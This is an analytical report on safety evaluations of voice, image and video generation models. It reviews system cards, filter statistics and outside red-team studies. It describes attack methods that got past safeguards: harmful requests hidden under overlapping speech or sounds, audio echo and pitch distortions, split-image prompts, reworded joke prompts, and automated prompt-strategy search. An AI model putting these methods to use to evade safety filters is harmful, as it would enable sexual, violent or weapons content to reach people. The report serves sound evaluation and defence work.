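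OpenAI also needed tests that it could repeat on every new version. It already had large sets of written test prompts, so it converted them to speech with text-to-speech software, played them to the model and mostly graded transcripts of the answers, which leave out the tone of voice. This method takes little work and lets testers directly compare typed and spoken versions of the same request. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* used the same method in 2026 to turn a written test of ability into a spoken one.

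The drawback is that text-to-speech programs produce calm, clear speech with no background noise, while real users have accents, mumble, start sentences over, get angry and call from buses. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such tests may miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. The tests also leave out interruption entirely, because a prepared recording plays to the end whatever the model does.

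A developer can add some of this artificially, for example by mixing in street noise or using voices with different accents. Emotion is harder to fake. Distressed people contradict themselves, go quiet, and return to the same subject ten minutes later, and a distressed sentence read in a sad voice doesn't reproduce this.

### Recorded users and synthetic voices in the GPT-Live tests

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 8, 2026) covers GPT-Live-1, for paying users, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, for free users. It describes two new sets of tests. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share their voice conversations, with steps to remove personal information. For the other, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, aiming at difficult and rare cases, and converted them to speech.

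In the table, the number before each arrow is the corresponding Advanced Voice Mode model's score, and the number after it is the new model's score. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.

| Category | Recorded, GPT-Live-1 | Recorded, mini | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
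| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

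The new models did better on every synthetic category, often by a lot. On the recordings, they improved most on illicit behavior and self-harm and otherwise changed little. GPT-Live-1 got worse on emotional reliance, with its score falling from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* defines this category as output related to unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. If the score is the share of safe answers, unsafe answers rose from 12 to 18 per hundred.

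OpenAI calls this a slight regression and adds that it is not statistically significant. That depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give, but a rough limit is easy to work out. If the two models' results are separate samples of *n* prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / *n*) = √(0.2532 / *n*)

A difference usually counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A difference of 0.06 falls short of that only if *n* is below about 270, so the test was probably too small to detect a change of this size reliably. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse.

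The way OpenAI chose the prompts also favors the new models. It built each category around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses, so the test would mostly miss new weaknesses on prompts that the old models handled well. The improvements are therefore likely to look larger than they would on neutral prompts. GPT-Live-1's decline on emotional reliance is more worrying because the test favored it.

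On the synthetic prompts, the same model's emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI says the results differ because the recordings contain longer histories, more ambiguity and persistent attempts to steer the model, while the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks. This makes sense for emotional reliance in particular, because attachment develops over many friendly exchanges, few of which look like a policy violation.

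The comparison can't show how much the synthetic voice itself matters, because the two sets differ in content as well as in sound. OpenAI could test this by converting the transcripts of the real recordings to synthetic speech and checking whether the scores change. It is also unclear whether the model received the real recordings or only their transcripts, since OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. If the model received only the transcripts, the test left out the recordings' accents and noise.

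Neither set measures over-refusal, so some of the gains may come from turning away more harmless requests.

### Red-teaming with the safeguards off

OpenAI also had its own staff and outside testers attack the models in several languages, over three rounds. They started with an early version that had no safety training, to learn what the model would do by default. Two more rounds followed as the training improved. In every round, OpenAI switched off the system-level safeguards (programs that monitor a live conversation) so that the testers could see how the model behaved on its own.

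Several of the risks they looked for barely exist in typed chat:

- **Child-coded voices.** The model may speak in a voice that sounds like a child's, which is especially dangerous in sexual conversations.
- **Impersonation.** A user may ask the model to imitate a real person.
- **Identifying speakers.** The model may name the person in a recording or infer sensitive traits from their voice.
- **Scams and manipulation.** A fluent, patient voice could be very useful to a telephone fraudster.
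- **Distorted audio.** An attacker may alter the sound of a request to get it past the model's refusals.

They also tested self-harm and emotional reliance, which occur in text too but may be stronger in a warm voice that replies at once.

In the early rounds, testers found the most serious problems in areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, so OpenAI concentrated its work there. The model complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, a clear improvement on 2024. OpenAI concludes that the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were "robust".

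Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of testers, the languages, the hours, the number of attempts or the success rate in any round. They can't tell, for example, whether the third round found fewer failures than the second. There is also reason to doubt the conclusion, because on real recordings GPT-Live-1 scored lowest on emotional reliance, one of the areas OpenAI had worked on. OpenAI also doesn't mention interruptions or overlapping speech, although full-duplex conversation was the main new feature.

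The safeguards were off, so the exercise also provides no evidence about them. In the live product, automated checks can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or end the conversation. Their value depends on how quickly they act and how often they cut off innocent callers, but OpenAI doesn't publish either figure. Speed matters because a check that takes ten seconds lets ten seconds of harmful speech through.

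### The cards that followed

OpenAI replaced both models on October 15, 2026, with GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for them. *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a summary of the results on the technology news site kv.by, reports that the new models generally match their predecessors but do worse on sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty. OpenAI intends to find out why and to improve in later releases.

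Performance on emotional reliance dropped for the second release in a row. One small drop could be chance, but two in the same category make chance a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's goal of making conversation feel more natural may conflict with limiting emotional reliance, since people become attached more easily to a more natural companion. Nobody has shown that this caused the drops.

The October card also covers honesty. GPT-Live-1.1 admitted problems in programming tasks more often than its predecessor, while Quip did so slightly less often than its own. In tests with internet access switched off, Quip did better than its predecessor and GPT-Live-1.1 did worse. As in July, these tests left out the live product's safeguards.

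OpenAI announced that ChatGPT better understands accents and people who switch languages mid-conversation. Brazil is one of the five largest markets for voice and dictation in ChatGPT, but the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026), found no accuracy figures for Brazilian Portuguese in the launch material. Understanding accents also matters for safety, because a model that mishears a user can miss a cry for help.

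Google also publishes cards for its voice models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on September 24, 2026, which covers both live conversation and speech generation. The two audio cards before it describe the testing in nearly identical terms. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" had helped to improve its live voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) used the same phrase for its translation and transcription models. The phrase would fit almost any product. For known limitations and acceptable use, both cards refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a general model rather than a voice product.

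### Hiding harm among other sounds

Independent researchers have tested some of what the company tests leave out. SACRED-Bench, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, mixes speech with other speech or with other sounds. A person can hear everything in the recordings, and the attacker needs no access to the model's internals. The test set has 2,481 attacks of three kinds:

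- In 400, a harmful request overlaps with harmless speech.
- In 1,364, harmless speech plays over a harmful sound, such as a lecture over the sounds of an intimate scene. The researchers took the harmful sounds from online videos.
- In 717, two synthetic speakers discuss something harmful, and a typed question refers to their conversation without naming the harm, for example by asking about "the device".

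For recordings that mix speech and sounds, the researchers ask the model whether the recording is suitable for some purpose, such as playing it to a small child, and the attack succeeds if the model approves. For the dialogues, the attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. The table shows the success rates and the share of 400 harmless recordings that the model wrongly flagged.

| Model | Overlapping speech | Harmful sound | Dialogue | False alarms |
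|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 88.6% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 99.6% | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.5% | 98.5% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 49.3% | 93.2% | 84.8% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 69.0% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 1.3% |

For 71% of the test set, failing means approving of a recording the model should have flagged, so the overall rate mainly shows that models are bad at noticing harmful sounds. That matters if a company uses them to screen audio, but it is a moderation mistake and doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The dialogues are closer to a jailbreak, and the commercial models failed on them between 54% and 79% of the time.

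The overall rates also don't match the table. Yang and colleagues report 66.75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.05% for GPT-4o, and describe these as averages weighted by the number of attacks of each kind. Weighting the figures in the table that way gives about 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 82% for GPT-4o. The separate rates for each kind of attack are safer to use.

Low false alarm rates can be misleading here as well. Qwen2-Audio flagged only 1.3% of the harmless recordings, but it also approved every harmful mixed recording, apparently because it labels nearly everything suitable.

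When asked to describe the overlapping recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro could perceive both voices in 93% of them, counting refusals on safety grounds as perception. So the model usually heard the words but didn't treat them as a warning. How easily it can hear the hidden voice still matters. In a test on 100 recordings, speeding up that voice raised the attack success rate from 42% to 61%.

The researchers tried to measure how much the sound contributed to the dialogues' success. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct harmful requests succeeded 58.0% of the time when typed and 65.0% when spoken, while the dialogue with its typed question succeeded 78.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of innocent text and harmful audio, but the dialogue also rewords the request. To separate the two effects, they would need a control like the one in *V-DEAL*, in this case a written transcript of the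 dialogue with the same question. The 58.0% for plain typed requests is also surprisingly high for a commercial model, which suggests that the judge was lenient. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models under test, although the researchers checked it against a person and another model.

The researchers also built a defense called SALMONN-Guard, a small open-weight model trained on about 10,000 recordings to check sound and text together before the main model answers. It let through 12.9% of the overlapping speech, 5.2% of the harmful sounds and 14.1% of the dialogues. Most of that success is on attacks built the same way as its training examples. On two older kinds of audio attack that were not in its training, it let through 0% and 3%, compared with 13.4% and 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It raised no false alarms in 400 recordings, but the true rate could still be as high as about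 0.75%, or 7,500 wrongly blocked conversations in every million.

### Changing how a request sounds

An attacker can also change how a prompt sounds without changing its words. Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Text* with 1,900 written prompts in three groups: general harmful content, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and so benefits from alarming results. They converted the prompts to speech with a small text-to-speech program, then applied simple effects such as an echo or a change of pitch, speed or volume. Each altered recording remained understandable. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were inappropriate.

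On general harmful content, most audio effects succeeded less than 10% of the time, but success rates were much higher on CBRN prompts. Plain synthetic speech succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.0% against the audio version of GPT-4o. Speech with an echo succeeded 74.0% of the time against GPT-4o and 75.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. On child exploitation prompts, one effect succeeded 63.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while rates for the other two models stayed below 25%.

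The same study found a similar pattern with images. An improved version of FigStep, which splits the harmful words across several small pictures, succeeded up to 89% of the time on CBRN prompts against Meta's Llama 4 models and up to 40.8% on general harmful content. Success rates against GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4.5V peaked at between 17% and 24% on CBRN prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models trained to refuse harmful text prompts match patterns in the input instead of understanding what it means. Their figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. The main audio comparison includes six spoken versions of each prompt and no typed one, so it can't show how much worse audio models do on speech than on text. The judge decided only whether an answer was inappropriate, so a useless answer from a model that half-understood a distorted recording could still count as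 a successful attack.

The difference between the groups of prompts is hard to explain by sound alone, since the echo is the same whatever the words are. A plausible reason is that technical questions often contain no obviously violent language, so a refusal depends on recognizing what the answer is for, and a small distortion is enough to disrupt that. A developer that tested only general harmful content in distorted speech would have found few problems. All three audio models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but testing only general harmful content can still miss failures on technical questions.

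### Does the safety carry over?

In ChatGPT, the voice model GPT-Live passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. *One model talks, another one thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how GPT-Live keeps talking while GPT-5.5 works, then adds the result to the conversation. The two models run separately but share the context of the conversation.

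OpenAI argues that delegated work will "reflect the safety training of the underlying model", which is convincing for some dangers. GPT-Live is less capable than GPT-5.5 and can't run code on its own. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that without delegation it could not plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Someone seeking serious help with a cyberattack would therefore need GPT-5.5 to do the work, and GPT-5.5 has its own refusals and monitoring.

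But small talk needs no web search or deep reasoning, so the voice model can handle it without handing it over to GPT-5.5. In those conversations, the voice model alone can harm a lonely user who is becoming dependent on the assistant, speak in an inappropriate voice, or guess who is speaking. GPT-5.5's training can't protect against these mistakes.

Even a delegated request passes through the voice model twice. The voice model first has to recognize that the task needs help, and it may describe the task to GPT-5.5 in a way that removes the warning signs. Sharing the context reduces this danger because GPT-5.5 can see what the user said earlier. But if the context is shared as a transcript, GPT-5.5 doesn't learn that the user sounded drunk or about nine years old. When the answer comes back, the voice model may shorten it for speech and drop a warning at the end.

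OpenAI ran its published evaluations with delegation switched on, which matches how people use the product. It didn't publish results with delegation off, or the share of test prompts that GPT-Live handed over to GPT-5.5. It is therefore unclear whether the scores, including the high safety scores on illicit behavior, come from the safety training of GPT-5.5 or of the voice model. Testing this would require running the same prompts three ways: spoken to GPT-Live with delegation, spoken to it without delegation, and typed directly to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5's safety carries over to spoken conversation, the first run should score about as well as the third.

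The answer could also change each time GPT-Live is paired with a different model. OpenAI plans to connect it to newer reasoning models as it releases them. In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. In the API, the voice model delegates to "the models and tools it is paired with", according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. A developer who pairs it with a weakly protected model gets that model's refusals, and the July scores don't apply to the combination.

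## Testing generated images, video and speech

Harmful text usually does damage through its reader, but a generated picture or recording can also harm the person it depicts, who may never have used the product. A user can turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, fabricate footage of a riot, or make a politician appear to confess to a crime.

The image generator in ChatGPT is the best-documented system, because OpenAI published safety figures for three versions of it in 2026. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that volume, one harmful image per million would mean 4,000 a week.

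### The checks on a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks that an image request must pass. Red teams attack each check differently.

First, a language model reads each prompt and refuses those that break OpenAI's policies. Testers try to describe a forbidden scene without the words that usually reveal it, or build it up over several edits so that no single prompt looks alarming. They also send harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a medical drawing, to see how many the check refuses.

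If the user uploads a picture, a second model checks it together with the prompt, because a beach photo and a request to change someone's clothes can each be harmless but together amount to an attempt to undress a real person. Testers upload photos of famous and unknown people, pictures with writing in them, and pictures from another company's generator.

The generator then draws the picture, which may show what the user asked for or something milder. The result changes from one attempt to the next, so testers send the same prompt many times. They also send prompts that don't specify a subject, to see what the model draws by default.

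A second model inspects the finished picture before the user gets it. Nudity and gore are visible in the picture, but a fake news photo of a politician's arrest is harder to judge, because the model would have to recognize the politician and know that the arrest never happened. It also can't tell from a picture whether the person shown agreed to appear in it.

Companies use dedicated classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to detect images of child sexual abuse, and the law limits how anyone may test these classifiers. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) reports that the UK's Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. In November, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier with a model card covering its accuracy in testing, in live use and across demographic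 groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move. Until then, they write, platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to find new abuse images, and the makers had published very little about how well they worked.

Once the user has the picture, OpenAI can only help others recognize it as AI-generated. Its images carry C2PA metadata, a standard record of their origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A red team would crop, compress and photograph the pictures to see which marks survive, but OpenAI's card gives no survival rates. The marks also help only if somebody checks them. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) describes a Google study of internet users in the US, Australia and the UK, which found that much of the non-consensual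 sexual content made with AI is sent by direct message or stays in private cloud storage. The check before delivery is therefore often the last realistic chance to stop such content.

### What each check contributes

For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI measured the prompt check and the image check separately. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the images, and had an automated grader judge each one ten times, taking the consensus as the result. For every image that broke the rules, OpenAI determined which of the two checks would have caught it. It did this for an instant mode and for a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws.

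| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught only 60 images that the image check missed, but without it, 87 forbidden images would have got through instead of 27. If an attacker's prompt looks completely innocent, it passes the prompt check, and only the image check can stop the result.

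Two checks work best together when they make different mistakes. If these two had erred independently, they would have missed about 20 of the same images (12.7% × 22.8% × 685). They actually missed 27 of the same images, so a few were hard for both, but the overlap was small.

Users would have been about equally safe in both modes, with forbidden images that got past the checks making up 0.87% of all images in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. This was despite the checks missing a much larger share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, 12.5%. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, so it made far fewer forbidden images. The ones it still made were probably less obvious and so harder to catch. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on what reaches it as well as on how good it is.

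*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an academic evaluation, found a similar contrast between generators from two other companies, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On a public benchmark called T2ISafety, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Nano Banana Pro quietly changed prompts to make the pictures safer, while Seedream either blocked a request or let it through unchanged. What got past Seedream's filters tended to be very toxic or disturbing. Changing the prompt limits the damage when a filter fails, but users may get something they didn't ask for without knowing why.

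### Reading the September table

For Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI replaced separate results for the two checks with three possible outcomes for each hard prompt: the system produced a safe image, blocked an unsafe one, or would have shown the user an unsafe one. OpenAI compared both models in the release, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0.

| Category | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe, shown | Flare: unsafe, shown | Images 2.0: unsafe, shown |
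|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
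| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sunburst failed to give a safe image for 23.0% of the prompts, and the checks blocked about 95% of those failures (21.9 of the 23.0 percentage points). They blocked over 99% of the failures on sexual prompts but only 78% of those on wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent crimes. This is probably because a nude is easy to recognize, while a picture that helps someone commit fraud can look like an ordinary document.

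The 0.00% for extremism looks like the best result in the table, but it rests on very few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number, but the percentages in that row fit a set of 39, with 33 safe images, 6 blocks and no failures. Suppose the true failure rate on prompts of this kind is *p*. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 39 tries is (1 − *p*)^39. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the one for which

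(1 − *p*)^39 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 0.074

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7.4%, more than four times Images 2.0's overall rate. OpenAI would need 299 prompts without a failure to bring that bound below 1%. Images 2.0's 2.56% in the same row comes from one failure, so it is no evidence that Images 2.0 was worse.

OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, but in some categories no improvement could have been significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. The figures in the sexual content row are consistent with 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. Even if Sunburst had failed on none, the chance of all four differences favoring the same system by luck would be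 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

The overall row is more informative. Its percentages fit 3,112 prompts, the size of April's instant-mode test, which would mean 34 failures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. The drop from 51 to 34 was not statistically significant, but it would have been if Sunburst had failed mostly on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed on. So no more than about ten prompts can have made both models fail. The failures seem to be scattered across the test set, partly by chance, and an attacker can exploit that by trying again. Blocking the prompts that worked last time would not help much.

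Images 2.0 also scored differently in the two cards. It showed unsafe images for 0.87% of hard prompts in April's instant-mode test and for 1.64% in September's comparison. OpenAI must have changed something, such as the prompts, the grader or the filters. If both tests had 3,112 prompts, the number of unsafe images rose from 27 to 51. That increase of 24 is larger than the 17-image difference between Sunburst and Images 2.0.

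The test also has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the new models refuse or water down legitimate requests more often. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that, because it chose difficult prompts, the results don't show how often unsafe images occur in normal use.

OpenAI also tested whether generated images could carry dangerous instructions. A bioweapons expert reviewed infographics made by Images 2.0 and judged a few accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI has since checked every input and output image against a special biology policy. It tested this check on 772 images and says the results are comparable to those of its text filters, but has not published the figures. For Images 2.5, it had the model answer existing biology and cybersecurity test questions inside an image, showing its working, and graded the answers. Neither model reached the "High"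 risk level, but OpenAI kept the stricter biology checks.

### When the picture moves

Images 2.6 followed on November 4 and can make GIFs. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) summarizes the system card. An unsafe image got past Sunburst's checks on 1.72% of 3,077 hard prompts, and past Flare's on 2.14%. Both figures look much worse than September's, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference from the 2.5 models, so the older models probably also did worse on the November test than on the September one. This is another reason not to compare scores across cards.

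As with video inputs, a GIF can break the rules even if no single frame does. OpenAI added rules for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledges that such violations remain hard to detect. The reported rates don't separate GIFs from other images.

Longer video with sound is even harder to test. OpenAI's last big test of it was for Sora 2, a generator that launched in September 2025 and closed in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), outside testers tried to produce forbidden videos, upload forbidden material, jailbreak the system and get around the app's protections. OpenAI then turned their several thousand prompts into an automated test.

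OpenAI ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which does what users ask without refusing. This produced many unsafe videos for testing the filters. The company then measured the share of unsafe videos the filters blocked and the share of harmless videos they let through.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
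| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

This is a better test than the one for images because the second column shows how often the filters block harmless videos. For self-harm, they missed 0.3% of unsafe videos but blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, which might include a film about recovery. For extremism and hate, they missed 3.2% of unsafe videos and blocked 0.9% of harmless ones. OpenAI seems to have accepted more false alarms for self-harm, where a miss could lead to a death.

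Sora 2's 95.10% to 99.70% and Images 2.5's 1.09% are not directly comparable. Sora 2's figures are the shares of unsafe videos that were blocked, while the image figure is the share of all hard prompts that produced an unsafe image that was not blocked. Converting the image figure to the share of unsafe results blocked gives about 95%, which makes the image generator look slightly worse than Sora 2.

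That comparison doesn't work either, because the filters were tested on different material. Sora 2's filters were tested on output from a model that refused nothing, so many of the bad videos were probably blatant. The image filters were tested on what was left after the generator had turned some requests into safe pictures, and the April figures for thinking mode show how much that can lower a catch rate. Sora 2's test also doesn't measure how many unsafe videos the normal model would have made. Suppose 1,000 hard prompts lead to 900 unsafe videos from a helpful-only model and 230 from one that softens requests. If the filters catch 95% in both cases, 45 videos get through from the first model and about 12 from the second. The prompts, the graders and the kind of output also differed between the two tests.

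### Voices, and leaving a feature out

Sora 2's filters checked the sound in its videos by reading a transcript, which can reveal a spoken threat but not that a voice imitates a real person's. The table of results also has no row for imitated voices. OpenAI relied mainly on rules to prevent such imitation. At launch, it blocked videos of real people, except users who had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo, and it did not let users upload video.

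A proper test of voice imitation would need recordings of real people, generated speech meant to sound like them, and a measure of how similar the two are. Testers would have to set a similarity limit strict enough to catch good imitations but loose enough not to flag people who merely have similar voices. They would also have to try several languages and lengths of recording, since a system might be safe with ten seconds of someone's speech but unsafe with ten minutes.

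Google instead withheld a voice feature from Gemini Omni Flash, which it launched on May 19, 2026. The model makes and edits video from text, pictures, sound and other videos, and it can change what people say in existing footage. That is more dangerous than inventing a video from nothing, because the face, the room and most of the recording are genuine. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the company writes that it is restricting this ability "for now" while it works out how to release it safely. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reports that Google also held back an avatar mode.

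Leaving a feature out is sensible when nobody knows how to filter it. But the restriction is a safeguard that needs testing, because the underlying model still has the capability. A red team should check, for example, whether a request to change the weather in a clip can also change the words.

Outsiders learn even less from this approach than from an imperfect test. Google's card mentions human red-teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red-teaming and an ethics review, but gives no results from any of them. Google promises evaluations once the model reaches outside developers, but only of abilities such as generating and editing video. *Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's developer page for the later version 1.1, lists technical limits such as clips of 3 to 10 seconds. If Google later releases speech editing, outsiders will have no published baseline to judge what had improved.

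### What outsiders got through

Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, published two kinds of attack on ChatGPT's images in 2026. In the first, it got around the safeguards to make sexualized images of real people (Mindgard, 2026). OpenAI told the BBC that it had fixed this, but the researchers found another way and showed the BBC a new image, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

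The other attack used a small change to a widely shared joke prompt. Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale found that this change made ChatGPT produce gore and sexual violence, although the prompt named no subject. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard told OpenAI in May and got an automated reply. OpenAI's first attempt to block the prompt was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted the company in June, it announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but small changes to the wording still worked, including when Mindgard checked again later.

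The prompts in this attack contain very little that a prompt check would flag, so blocking it depends almost entirely on the image check. OpenAI's announced fix targeted the prompt, which users can reword endlessly. A better image check would have worked however they phrased the request, because the wording doesn't change what gore looks like. OpenAI says it also combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material.

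Mindgard's findings show that ordinary users could have reached these images, but nobody can compare them with OpenAI's 1.09% without a count of failed attempts. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, whose image tools people also use inside a social network.

White Circle, another AI security company, did measure success rates. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker built on an open-weight language model that no longer refuses requests. Most such attackers repeatedly reword one prompt. RISE develops general strategies for writing prompts, keeps those that work best and uses them to write prompts for other scenes. The tested model generates three images from each prompt, and the attack succeeds if at least one clearly breaks the rules. The main comparison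 is on nudity, because every company tested prohibits it and people agree about it more than about hate or violence.

Earlier studies reported attack success rates as high as 86% on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues blame much of this on bad graders. They labeled about 1,300 images by hand and compared their labels with the results of grading programs that other researchers use. On DALL·E 3's images, a popular nudity detector called NudeNet found only 8% of the real violations. Another grader, InternVL2, found 79%, but about two-thirds of the images it flagged were harmless. One older attack had a 100% success rate according to its own grader, but 0% when the team rescored its output. The team's grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria, was right about two-thirds of the time when it flagged a DALL·E 3 image, so people confirmed the final results.

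White Circle later tested newer models too. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives the results:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 13.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | 20.7% |

In one test, Flare did more than twice as badly as the model before it. In OpenAI's own test, however, Flare's rate of unsafe sexual images was about half that of Images 2.0 (1.04% against 2.07%).

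Part of the gap in size comes from different counting methods. White Circle gives each prompt three chances, so a 7.8% success rate per prompt means 2.6% to 7.8% of individual images broke the rules, depending on how often one prompt produced several bad images. Even 2.6% is well above 1.04%. The rest of the gap probably comes from RISE adapting to its target, as MM-Plan did, while OpenAI's prompts stay fixed. A filter can improve on familiar prompts while getting weaker against new ones.

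White Circle's result for each model depends on the quality of the strategies its search found, so a luckier search could change the ranking. Members of the research team labeled the images themselves, and their agreement was only moderate on nudity (0.46 to 0.57 out of 1) and lower on the other categories (0.24 to 0.38). OpenAI's automated grader has to make the same kinds of judgment about hate and self-harm, so small differences in those rows deserve little weight.

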